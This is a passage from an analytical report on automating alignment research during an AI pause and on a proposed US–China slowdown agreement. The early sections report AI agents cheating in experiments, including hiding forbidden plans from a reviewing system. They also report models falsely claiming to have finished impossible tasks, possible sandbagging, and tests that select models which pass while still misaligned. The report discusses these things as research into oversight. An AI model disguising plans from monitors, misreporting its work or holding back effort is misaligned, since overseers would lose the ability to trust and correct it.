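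The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. Their methods also improved results on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and remained effective on models up to 4.7 times as large. These results are better evidence than a high score on the original benchmarks alone, which an agent could have raised by overfitting.

The comparison with people is less clear. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers worked on. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while proposals from six researchers closed 20% on average. But when Anthropic compared the best proposals on deception, the agents' method performed only 20% better. The researchers could not test and revise their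 ideas, while each team of agents could choose the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose what to measure, AI systems search for promising methods, and people refine what the systems find.

This division of labour is cheaper, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips used for training, while the researchers earned $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. However, the agents mostly refined techniques that people had already published. On sycophancy, 98% of their attempts trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on an existing method. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how well they would do on a problem for which no good approach exists.

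Another test was closer to the proposed chain of models, because a slightly weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In 60 hours it tried more than 50 approaches and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. It needed only about 2,400 training examples. But the same kind of automated audit guided the search and measured the outcome, which favours Sonnet 5. The researchers also did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

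In the main experiment, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent reran the same method in the hope of a lucky score. In eight cases, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the system reviewing its proposals would approve it. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these cheats. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal an intention to cheat in its written reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

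Together, these experiments suggest that AI can already do some kinds of alignment research much faster and more cheaply than people. The fixed share may be small when researchers know what failure they are looking for and have a good way to measure it. In these experiments, people had worked out both in advance. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is shifting from coming up with ideas and carrying them out to designing good tests. A company that entered a pause with few reliable tests would have to spend part of the pause creating them, at a pace much closer to human research.

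### What AI's mathematical results imply

AI systems settled long-standing conjectures in 2026, which makes it hard to argue that they can only repeat what people already know, or that they can't do alignment research just because it requires original ideas. People also don't have to trust the system that wrote a proof, because software can check it, and a sound checker would reject an invalid proof even from a scheming AI.

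Irving thinks alignment theory may be unusually easy to automate, because AI systems can suggest conjectures, look for counterexamples, run numerical experiments and verify proofs. He also thinks theory is badly neglected because AI companies have had so much success with trial and error. Negative results would also be useful, since a proof that an oversight method must fail under certain conditions could persuade developers to abandon it before they rely on it.

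However, a proof only shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and someone has to decide whether those assumptions describe a real AI system. For example, a theorem might show that honesty is the best strategy for AI systems that debate each other in front of a human judge, provided that the judge's errors are random. If human judges share a bias, the theorem remains true but offers little protection. Choosing the right assumptions is a fuzzy task. The mathematical results are a reason to expect a small fixed share in theoretical work, but they are much weaker evidence about how quickly researchers could apply that work to an actual model.

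### Work that looks right but is wrong

A pause alone would not remove the danger that convincing but mistaken research leads people to trust a misaligned model. Models already misreport their results when they cannot do a task. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely said in 29% of samples that it had finished such a task. Testers can easily catch these cases because they know the task is impossible, but in new research nobody knows beforehand whether a task can be done.

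AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers do not think to look for. For example, an AI system might give a test for scheming a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. The mistake is simple to fix once people know about it, but until then the test results could be worthless.

Combining many results can also make people overconfident, even if each result is correct, because the results may share a mistaken assumption. Suppose people initially think a new model is as likely to be scheming as not. AI systems then give it ten tests that an honest model always passes and a scheming one passes half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that this theory is wrong,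 in which case a scheming model would pass every test. The probability of scheming after ten passes is then about 9%. Copies of the same AI system are especially likely to share an assumption like this, because they have the same training.

Human researchers make mistakes and share assumptions too. In most sciences, experiments eventually expose the errors, as they did with the idea that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. The institute's researchers doubt that alignment researchers can rely on this process, because the experiment that exposes the error might be the deployment of a dangerous model.

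One response is to break hard judgements into smaller ones that people can make more reliably, for instance by having AI systems debate a claim until they reach a point a person can settle. Another is to train AI on similar problems with known answers and hope that good judgement carries over. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* considers these the leading approaches but finds serious gaps in both. Debates do not show how to combine ten results that might share a hidden flaw, and people cannot confirm that good judgement has carried over to questions they cannot answer themselves.

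A pause weakens this objection because it gives researchers more time to check important results and lets them reject work they don't understand. Careful checking also increases the fixed share. If that share rose from 20% to 50%, a three-year pause would yield six years of research instead of 13, but those six years might be worth considerably more.

Even sound research on human-level systems may not apply to superintelligence. Irving expects a "phase shift" once models become better than the people supervising them, and all the evidence so far comes from below that point. He recalls a model called Sparrow at the AI company DeepMind, which had learned fairly well not to make racist remarks when answering factual questions. After the team trained it to write poetry as well, it readily wrote racist poems. The developers could see this failure and change the training, but they might not be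 able to do the same with a superintelligence.

Researchers can imitate part of this shift by having weak models supervise stronger ones, as Wen and colleagues did. Such experiments are the best available substitute for evidence about superintelligence, but the strong model in Wen and colleagues' experiment was still far less capable than the people studying it.

### Systems that deliberately hold back

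A scheming system could do worse work than it is capable of, which is known as sandbagging. It might steer researchers away from methods that would expose it, or help build a successor that shares its goals. Cheating to get a high score leaves evidence that people can find, but sandbagging may look like an ordinary lack of progress. Researchers can compare the system with other models or with people on a familiar benchmark, but they don't know what an honest effort would have achieved on an unsolved problem.

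Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) argues that developers can manage this risk without fully understanding how to align a model. They would build several largely independent ways of detecting misalignment. Whenever one gave a warning, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. The essay argues that even half a dozen good detection methods should catch any potentially catastrophic misalignment in early human-level systems.

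The main weakness is that repeated attempts can select for a model that passes the tests while remaining misaligned. Suppose one training attempt in a hundred produces such a model. If half of all attempts produce an aligned model, the first model to pass has about a 2% chance of being misaligned. If only one attempt in twenty produces an aligned model, the chance is about 17%. The same tests therefore provide much less safety when alignment is hard, and nobody knows beforehand how often training will succeed.

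According to the essay, its approach will probably start failing once systems reason much better than people, since they might then find ways around the tests that no human would think of. Even near human level, if researchers cannot tell whether a system is holding back, they have to repeat or check much of its work, and lose some of the speed that made it useful.

### Whether AI helps capabilities more than safety

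AI may speed up capabilities research more than safety research, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, but that figure covers both kinds of work, so it does not show that safety research is keeping up.

AI may speed up alignment research less than capabilities research, which is a strong argument for slowing capabilities research. This difference matters much less during a pause that holds, because alignment research can catch up even with less help from AI. The problem returns when development resumes and AI systems start to build more capable successors.

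Greenblatt describes the problem as a tax, meaning the effort needed to keep new systems trustworthy as a percentage of the effort needed to make them more capable. At a 100% tax, a careful developer has to put as much effort into safety as into capabilities, so in the simplest case it would advance half as fast as an equally well-equipped rival that ignores safety. At 1,000%, it would advance one-eleventh as fast. Greenblatt thinks the tax could be negligible or well above 100%. He expects it to fall over time, because AI makes research labour abundant and safety work depends more on labour, and less on compute, than capabilities work does. Abundant labour would not help with experiments that need a great deal of compute.

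### Whether AI has the skills that alignment research needs

Some critics of *AI 2040* think alignment research lacks fundamental insights that more experiments will not supply. They argue that the skills AI systems have, or will soon have, are not what holds the field back. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* asks whether aligning superintelligence requires "extreme philosophical competence". If so, the fixed share could be close to 100% until AI systems acquire that competence, and pausing before then would gain hardly any extra research.

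In a partial reply, Wen and colleagues question whether good judgement about what to try is as important as it seems, because a large and varied set of attempts can also lead to a good method. In their experiment, some elegant ideas did worse than simple ones. Making many attempts works when a score shows which one succeeded. Philosophical questions have no such score, so people may still have to assess each answer themselves.

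Routine help from AI is still useful if it gives people more time for the questions AI cannot answer. If researchers spend 60% of their time on tasks that AI could do almost instantly, handing over those tasks would let them do about two and a half times as much of their remaining work, provided that checking the AI's output didn't take up the time saved. AI systems can therefore speed up alignment research considerably before anyone could safely hand all of it to them.

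Better measurements could settle part of this disagreement before a pause begins. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes giving AI systems the notes, code and meeting records from research projects that finished after the systems' training data ends. Researchers would ask the systems to continue the work and compare them with people. Because the researchers already know the real outcome, they could see which steps the AI makes faster and where it goes wrong. Projects that depended on a new concept would be particularly informative, because the benchmark experiments of 2026 did not test whether AI systems could come up with one.

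## A slowdown agreement between the United States and China

A pause of several years would need the consent of both the United States and China, because if only one paused, the other could overtake it. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes in detail how the two countries might slow down together. The AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction, though one plausible enough to aim for. It is written as a year-by-year story. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that the American government in the story makes only good choices, while other countries follow their own interests and try to thwart it when that benefits them.

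### The terms of Plan A

In the story, AI is the dominant issue in the American presidential election of 2028, and in 2029 the new president proposes that the United States and China regulate AI jointly. Both countries stop AI development for about six months while they set up inspections.

The United States and China begin with the supply of new chips. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments order these firms to sell only to licensed customers and send inspectors to check. They then trace the chips already in use. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and many of the rest can be found through sales records. By one estimate, the governments could find 98.5% of the chips, which leaves some for a possible covert project. Finally, they move the chips they find to licensed data centres that each country lets the other inspect.

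Alexander thinks the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that governments could start without it by switching the chips off and sending people to check that they were cold, but the economy would lose the use of the chips in the meantime. He estimates that the first equipment would cost less than ten billion dollars, and that monitoring would then add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

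The agreement separates data centres that serve customers from those that train models. The connections between chips in the customer-serving centres are so slow that training a large model there would be extremely inefficient. The training centres publish a continuous record of their activity, including how companies train their models and which alignment techniques they use. Companies keep little secret besides the weights of their models.

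Kokotajlo argued for this openness against some of his co-authors, who thought ordinary audits would probably be enough. He worries that a company could do forbidden work between an auditor's visits, or pass off dangerous training as alignment research. Public records would let rival companies and independent scientists look for such violations too. He also thinks openness is probably the part of the plan that governments are least likely to adopt.

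Some readers think that openness about research methods would defeat the plan's purpose. In the discussion of the plan's release by the AI Futures Project, one pointed out that Google published the design behind today's language models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic built their success on it. This reader would let only researchers with security clearances see new methods, and would place Chinese officials inside American laboratories and Americans inside Chinese ones. Another commenter replied that if only the two governments knew of a very efficient method, each could secretly use it. A co-author of the plan added that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge whether a system was safe.

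From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models up to a capability limit that both countries raise together. Each country supervises its own companies, watches what the other permits and objects when it is alarmed. There is no global regulator. In 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators approve, but American regulators fear that such a system could acquire dangerous abilities after passing its safety tests. The two presidents bargain and threaten until both agree to ban the work.

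After a few years, the world might have 10 to 100 times as much compute as when the agreement began. Kokotajlo guesses that this would make AI research three to ten times as fast if the race resumed. One proposed safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction", under which each country can destroy the data centres the other has built since the agreement began. The chips could be designed to stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. A cruder option is for the United States to build its new data centres in Mongolia and for China to build its own in Canada. Each could then seize the other's data centres without attacking its homeland, and the owners would presumably destroy the chips before losing them.

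Around the middle of the 2030s, companies reach top-expert-level AI and development stops again. By then AI is transforming the economy so quickly that governments limit growth to one doubling a year. They also have to keep the American and Chinese economies in balance. Alexander calculates that if America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would increase about ninefold in ten years. Governments therefore confine the fastest growth to special zones that every party can inspect.

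During this pause, a vast number of AI systems work on alignment. Once people are very confident that some of these systems are fully aligned, which happens around 2040 in the scenario, governments give them the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Human leaders continue to decide ordinary policy. Building superintelligence requires even stronger evidence of alignment. In the scenario, this happens soon after the handover, but Alexander says that was for the sake of the narrative and that he would let the AI systems take until 2100 if they wanted that long to be sure.

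Kokotajlo would extend the pause while alignment remained unsolved or if society was in turmoil. He would shorten it if the next American government had already said it would end the pause and several independent lines of evidence suggested that the systems were aligned.

### How likely the authors think it is

According to 80,000 Hours, the authors give Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. In an August interview for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the host said that Kokotajlo had raised his own estimate from 15% to 18% after the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. Kokotajlo had also lowered the chance of an unrestrained race from 30% to 20%. He believes the plan would still end in catastrophe 15% of the time if adopted, so his estimates imply about a 15% chance that governments adopt it and avoid catastrophe. These are personal judgements, but they come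 from people who have reason to hope the plan succeeds.

Timing is one reason for the low odds. The agreement in the story begins in 2029, but in July Kokotajlo thought there was a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. The project's later forecasts put the date even earlier. An agreement that followed the story's timetable might therefore come too late to prevent this automation.

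### What each side would gain and give up

Both countries would benefit from a lower risk of losing control of AI. Kokotajlo thinks even an official who dismisses this danger should worry about war, because a country that expects its rival to gain overwhelming power may attack before that happens. An American official might also worry that whoever controlled the first superintelligence, whether a president or a chief executive, could end democracy at home.

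If China is behind, it would also gain an enforced tie in place of a probable defeat, and it would get America's best methods through open research instead of having to steal them. Washington may refuse for the same reasons. Kokotajlo calls sharing algorithms a serious concession, although he assumes that Chinese intelligence already obtains most of them. In return, the United States would keep its lead in compute while the agreement lasted.

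A simple model shows how much danger it might take to persuade both sides. Suppose that whoever wins the race gets all the benefits of advanced AI and the loser gets none. A government that cares only about its own share should sign if

s × (1 − d) > w × (1 − c)

where s is its share of the benefits under the agreement, w is the chance it gives itself of winning the race, and d and c are the risks of catastrophe with the agreement and without it. Let d be 15%, Kokotajlo's figure for Plan A. The table shows how high each government would have to put the risk of a race before it preferred to sign. The chances of winning are invented for illustration.

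| Shares (US–China) | US, expecting to win with 80% probability | China, expecting to win with 20% probability | China, expecting to win with 60% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 47% | Signs at any risk | 29% |
| 60–40 | 36% | Signs at any risk | 43% |

Offering the United States a larger share of the benefits makes it easier to persuade. China will accept a smaller share if it expects to lose a race anyway, but it will be harder to persuade if it is confident of winning. If the two governments agree on their chances of winning, some division of the benefits will suit them both as long as a race is more dangerous than the agreement. But if the United States gives itself an 80% chance and China gives itself 60%, no division will satisfy both unless they put the risk from a race above about 39%. Overconfidence on both sides can prevent an agreement that would make both safer.

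Kokotajlo believes that a race would more likely than not end in loss of control, so by his estimates both countries should sign. But either government may disagree with those estimates. The model may also overstate the case for signing, because it assumes that both sides would keep their word and leaves out the possibility that the country that lost a race would still get some of the benefits.

It is unclear whether China expects to lose. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of the plan, puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies. A rising power may not believe that it needs such an intrusive agreement to avoid defeat, even if it does need one. Kokotajlo made a similar point in July, saying that Chinese leaders probably did not take loss of control very seriously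 and believed that time was on their side. He thought they would not want an agreement while they believed this, but expected them to change their minds if they realised that American compute would keep them behind.

In its reply to the critique, the AI Futures Project accepted that China would have less reason to sign if it were catching up, but argued that the United States would then have more. This is a fair answer to the claim that nobody would want an agreement, but it does not show that both countries would want one at the same time. In the model, an even split is easiest to agree on when each side thinks it has a 50% chance of winning, so the best time to negotiate may be when the race is close and both governments know it.

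A frightening incident could also change both governments' minds at once. The AI Futures Project has run about a hundred war games in which people play the governments, the companies and the AI systems, usually starting a few months before AI automates its own research. In some, the American and Chinese players suddenly agreed to shut AI down together, often after a system had escaped, but by then it was usually too late. About ten other games began with both countries already interested in something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. The games are weak evidence about what real leaders would do, but they suggest that an agreement can look impossible until shortly before it happens, and that waiting for a crisis to produce one is very risky.

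Kokotajlo's historical example is the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, which was unthinkable until Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. The two countries continued to spy on each other while their staffs planned the war together. He imagines Plan A working similarly, with hundreds of officials in constant contact, rather than as a treaty that needs little further work once leaders sign it.

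### Settling disputes without destroying the chips

*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes in detail how governments would watch each other and destroy each other's chips, but hardly explains how they would settle a dispute before resorting to that. Countries usually sign agreements to make bargaining more predictable. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a procedure for resolving trade disputes so that the stronger country does not simply get its way. The critique asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", since the outcome of the 2031 episode depends on two presidents threatening each other.

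The missing procedure may be hard to supply. With only two main parties, nobody could break a tie. If other countries had votes, China might fear being outvoted by democracies, and the United States might be just as unwilling to let others decide. The AI Futures Project replied that its members had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. It also argued that openness and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments had to handle each dispute as it arose.

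Governments would still have to be willing to sign an agreement that includes a kill switch. For an official in Beijing or Washington, the danger from AI is uncertain, while the kill switch would give a rival a definite way to cripple the economy. According to the critique, China might use it if its own economy depended less on AI, or an unstable American president might use it for reasons unrelated to AI. Nuclear deterrence can rely on radar to detect a missile launch, whereas the corresponding alarm for AI might be a disagreement among experts about whether a training method was dangerous.

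Kokotajlo wants destruction to be very costly so that nobody threatens it over a tariff. His interviewer, drawing on an argument by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, raised the problem that a country might then break the rules openly, expecting its rival to tolerate the breach rather than wreck both economies. Kokotajlo accepts that this could happen when other countries are worried but think things will probably be fine.

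Inspections would let each government see what the other was doing, but would not give either a sufficient reason to comply. That reason has to come from fear of AI, the benefits of the agreement or a credible threat of punishment. Kokotajlo expects the benefits to grow each year, because a collapse of the agreement would destroy increasingly valuable data centres. But this would also make governments more reluctant to severely punish anything short of an emergency, so they would probably have to respond to most breaches with smaller penalties, such as tariffs or export restrictions.

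The agreement might be easier to sign if governments banned new data centres and let algorithms improve instead, as Davidson suggests. There would then be no large stock of new chips to destroy. Kokotajlo says he would be very happy with this version, but he prefers his own because nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and because a safe way of building AI might need ten times as much compute as an unsafe one.

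The other change would replace open research with inspections that reveal much less. Chinese auditors could bring a device containing their own AI systems into an American data centre. The systems would examine everything, report only whether the company had broken a rule, and then be destroyed along with the device. American auditors would do the same in China. This device does not yet exist. The United States would no longer have to give away its algorithms, but scientists and the public would lose the information that Kokotajlo considers so important for safety.

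### Powers the two governments do not yet have

Plan A also depends on powers that the two governments would first have to acquire. Smugglers have brought American chips into China despite US export controls, and Kokotajlo warns that even the Chinese government may not know where they all are, which would prevent it from declaring them all. China could therefore be sincere about an agreement and still fail to convince Washington that it had no secret project. Kokotajlo favors either enforcing the export controls or repealing them, since weak enforcement encourages smuggling without keeping the chips out. Some people also think the controls have made China more suspicious of American proposals on AI.

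The US government would have to make private companies publish their most valuable secrets. Kokotajlo wants a law that explicitly lets the government stop rapid, AI-driven research, with Congress or the courts checking how the president uses that power. A reader of the plan's announcement doubted that the companies would stay private, because politicians who believed superintelligence was near would have strong reasons to take them over, and those who did not believe it would see no need for an agreement with China.

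Governments can change course quickly. Kokotajlo points out that the Trump administration went from opposing nearly all AI regulation to ordering a halt to the deployment of a Claude model, out of concern that users could get around the model's safeguards. However, stopping one product is far easier than opening every American training centre to Chinese inspectors.

The powers that the plan requires could also be abused. Kokotajlo says that people's conversations with AI would stay as private as they are today, but *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan would protect privacy only weakly. It says the plan would allow at most 100,000 top-end chips worldwide, or their equivalent, to serve customers under a firm guarantee that nobody keeps their data. The limit for chips without that guarantee is 100 billion. If both limits were reached, only about one chip in a million would offer full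 privacy. The AI Futures Project replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share, and that the alternatives short of a complete halt would lead to worse surveillance.

A commenter argued that for any version of the plan that protects citizens, there is a similar version that does not, and both governments might prefer the second. They could keep the chip inspections, which each needs to trust the other, and drop the privacy rules, which neither needs. Both countries could therefore sign an agreement that lacks the protections originally proposed.

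### What other countries would want

Alexander thinks that the United States and China could make the agreement work without other countries, which would join as observers with little voting power. In return, the observers would get access to the AI systems, a share of the wealth and some of the data centres. Kokotajlo thinks the agreement could not stay limited to two countries for long. Taiwan manufactures many of the most advanced chips, other countries control other parts of the supply chain, and more countries would build powerful AI as the research became public. In the story, most major countries join within a year or two to form a group called the Consortium.

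Many of these countries have good reasons to support a slowdown. India, for instance, would take little comfort in a few Chinese companies being close behind the American ones if neither country shared its power. Plan A would help Indian companies catch up by giving them time and published methods.

But countries that become necessary to the agreement can demand concessions. Kokotajlo's interviewer suspected that many Canadians would protest against hosting Chinese data centres that might be destroyed in a crisis. Kokotajlo replied that another country could take Canada's place, and that Mongolia might welcome data centres because they would give it influence over AI. A host could seize or destroy the chips on its territory, so the United States and China would have to trust it as well as each other. Kokotajlo expects difficult negotiations over who can destroy what, and thinks it very plausible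 that they will fail.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

By December 2026, the United States and China were discussing the dangers of AI but were still far from Plan A. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). The channel could help prevent a misunderstanding if an AI system escaped, and it might become the first part of the constant contact that Kokotajlo has in mind.

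Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

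None of these reported commitments would require either country to count its chips, admit inspectors or limit the training of new models. The commitment on military decisions would be hard to check even if it were in writing, because counting chips would not show whether an officer considered an AI system's advice or merely approved it.

The clearest sign of change came from China in November, when *Qiushi*, the theoretical journal of the Communist Party, published an essay warning that leading models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to a LessWrong post, *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does not commit the government to anything, but it weakens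 Kokotajlo's assumption in July that China's leaders were not taking the danger seriously. He made his 18% estimate before the essay and both summits.

Kokotajlo also now wishes the agreement in the story had started with American regulation, partly because of criticism from Richard Ngo, who thinks domestic concerns may shape AI policy more than the race does. China would be more likely to believe an American president who had already accepted costly limits at home than one whose companies were still racing. Kokotajlo imagines the president announcing the limits and inviting China to negotiate similar ones within four weeks. If China refused, the United States would give up some of its lead, but probably not much while Chinese developers continued to rely on American advances.

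Each government could begin with AI rules it wanted for its own reasons, and would need the other's consent only when the rules became strict enough to make it lose the race. This route became somewhat more realistic in November. China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. In the United States, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although it would still need Trump's signature.

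## How long governments would keep to an agreement

In *AI 2040*, the agreement between the United States and China begins in 2029 and has to hold for about ten years. Before then, it might dissolve, or it might survive only on paper after inspections had lapsed and its members had stopped respecting its limits.

The Belfer Center's *Post New START* (2026) reports that in 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and rejected inspections and exchanges of data. The treaty formally lasted until February 2026, but for its final three years neither country could use it to check on the other.

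### Forecasts by the plan's authors

Lifland estimates a roughly 35–40% risk that a deal would dissolve or be impaired within five years, with the two outcomes contributing about equally. He stresses that his error bars are wide. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the team behind the plan estimates a risk of roughly 48% within ten years.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a breakdown of the agreement was the second most worrying way for Plan A to fail, after regulators mistakenly approving a dangerous system. He expects a lot of yelling over what each country lets its companies do, and thinks tensions could become too high for the two sides to settle their differences.

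Lifland prefers Plan A to the early halt of Plan S mainly because of the risk that governments' adherence to an agreement would decline. Both he and Kokotajlo say Plan S would be more attractive if they were confident that an agreement would last.

These forecasts come from people who helped design the agreement and have thought about its weak points in unusual detail. But they have no track record of forecasting AI treaties, because no such treaty exists.

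### What the forecasts imply

If the risk of decline is the same every year, the chance that an agreement is still working after t years is

S(t) = (1 − h)ᵗ

where h is the yearly risk. The middle of Lifland's range, 37.5% over five years, leaves a 62.5% chance of survival and implies a yearly risk of about 9%. At that rate, 61% of agreements would decline within ten years.

The estimated chance that an agreement fails within ten years is only 48%, which implies that an agreement that survives its first five years is much less likely to fail in the next five. Its chance of surviving those years would be 0.52 / 0.625, or about 83%, and its yearly risk of failure would fall to 3.6%.

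| Yearly risk of decline | Still working after 5 years | Still working after 10 years | Expected working life within the first 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% throughout | 62.5% | 39% | 6.5 years |
| 9% for five years, then 3.6% | 62.5% | 52% | 6.8 years |

An agreement that lasts the whole decade counts as ten years in the expected working life. The calculation also assumes that an agreement never recovers from decline and that an impaired agreement provides no benefit. If impairment accounts for half of the lost time and an impaired agreement still provides half the benefit, the figure in the second row rises to about 7.6 years.

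The drop in risk after year five may not be real, because Lifland was giving his own view of the first five years and his co-authors may be more optimistic. If they estimated the five-year risk at 30%, their ten-year estimate would imply that the annual risk falls only slightly after year five, from 6.9% to 5.8%.

The risk could also appear to fall without any agreement becoming safer. Suppose half of all possible agreements are solid, with a 1% chance of declining each year, and the other half are fragile, with a chance of about 21%. Then 37.5% would decline within five years and 50% within ten, close to the published forecasts. The average risk would fall because most of the agreements left after five years would be solid. Surviving the early years would then be good evidence that an agreement was solid, but it would not make a fragile agreement solid.

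Under Plan A, AI development takes about five years to reach top-expert level and then pauses. On these figures, more than a third of agreements would decline before the pause began, and about one in six of the rest would decline during it.

### The record of arms control

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls arms control the clearest precedent. START and New START lasted a few decades, he writes, but the nuclear agreement with Iran "barely made it two years". He concludes that governments should plan to achieve what they want from an AI agreement within a decade or two. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* similarly argues that, if the agreement will eventually fail, building superintelligence earlier under good conditions is better than stopping completely and building it later in a chaotic race.

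The table dates each agreement from the year governments concluded it to the year it expired or a main party left or suspended it.

| Agreement | Years | How it ended | An important difference from an AI slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, limiting warships | 1922–1936 | Some members broke it, and Japan gave notice | Battleships are hard to hide |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | The US withdrew | Missile defences have no commercial use |
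| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987–2019 | The US withdrew, citing Russian violations | Both sides kept other nuclear weapons |
| START and New START | 1991–2023 | Russia suspended New START | Both sides kept enough weapons to deter an attack |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2015–2018 | The US withdrew | Only Iran had to limit its nuclear programme |

Together these agreements lasted 111 years and ended five times, a rate of about 4.5% a year. At that rate, about 20% of agreements would end within five years and 36% within ten. The risk Lifland forecasts for the first five years is nearly twice as high, but the 3.6% a year implied for the next five is slightly below the historical rate.

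Five cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the result depends on how one counts them. For example, START and New START were separate treaties, and New START lasted 13 years before Russia suspended it. All five agreements have also ended, which makes the rate look worse than it would in a sample that included agreements still in force. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has been in force since 1970, and North Korea is the only country to have withdrawn from it.

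Other choices make the record look better than it was. Lifland counts impairment as well as dissolution, but the table mostly records formal endings. The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty in 2014, five years before it withdrew. Several countries had also violated the naval treaty, at least in spirit, before Japan gave notice (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

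An agreement can also end without having failed. Scher and colleagues cite the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. A later agreement replaced it, keeping its rules and creating the World Trade Organization. A stronger AI agreement could similarly replace an earlier one.

### Which agreements governments sign

The table is also selective because it includes only treaties that governments were willing to sign. It omits failed proposals such as the Baruch Plan, the United States' 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union did not accept. The table therefore shows how long agreements last once rivals have found terms they can accept, but it provides little evidence about whether they will find such terms.

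Lifland's forecast also assumes that governments have signed, so this selection does not necessarily make the comparison misleading. But governments might sign an AI agreement for different reasons. It might be weaker than a treaty that diplomats negotiated for years if governments rushed into it after a frightening incident, or stronger if they signed only because both sides deeply feared superintelligence.

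Nuclear treaties also required less of their members. Under START, the United States and the Soviet Union could each dismantle thousands of weapons and still destroy the other, so a small amount of cheating would not have decided the outcome of a war. A secret AI project might give one country a decisive advantage. The National Institute for Public Policy, which is sceptical of arms control for AI, objects that treaties count and cap a class of weapons, while AI is a general-purpose technology. It thinks China is behind in several critical areas and would gain by slowing everyone else while it tried to speed up.

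Environmental agreements are closer to an AI slowdown in their economic cost, and their success has varied widely. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites the Montreal Protocol, under which nearly every country helped phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Industry could replace many of those chemicals at a tolerable cost. Fossil fuels are harder to replace, and compliance with the Paris Agreement on climate change has been much weaker. Finke reports that only 57 of its 194 members had submitted their new emissions plans by September 2025, although these were due in February. The United States has withdrawn twice and is the only country to have left.

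A slowdown would be closer to the Paris case if governments saw advanced AI as essential to growth, and closer to the Montreal case if weaker or safer systems could provide most of the benefits. Plan A tries to create the second situation by letting companies keep selling AI and improving it gradually.

### Elections, crises and expiry dates

American presidents ended three of the five agreements in the table, all negotiated under earlier presidents. George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty, and Donald Trump withdrew from the INF Treaty and the Iran deal. The Senate had approved both treaties, so making an AI agreement a formal treaty would not necessarily protect it from a president who disliked it.

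An agreement lasting from 2029 to 2040 would have to survive the American elections of 2032 and 2036. If each had a 15% chance of producing a president who abandoned it, the agreement would have a 28% chance of ending for this reason alone. The agreement would probably also have to survive a change of leadership in China, since Xi Jinping would turn 87 in 2040.

Kokotajlo has seen slowdowns collapse in war games. In one, governments limited compute for AI development but didn't require companies to publish their research. They kept tightening the limit, so few people could work with advanced systems, and alignment research advanced little over several years. A new American administration then removed the restrictions, developers raced to superintelligence, and misaligned systems took over. Kokotajlo recalls something like this happening about twice. Voters and politicians may be more willing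 to abandon a slowdown that has visible drawbacks but has produced little safety research.

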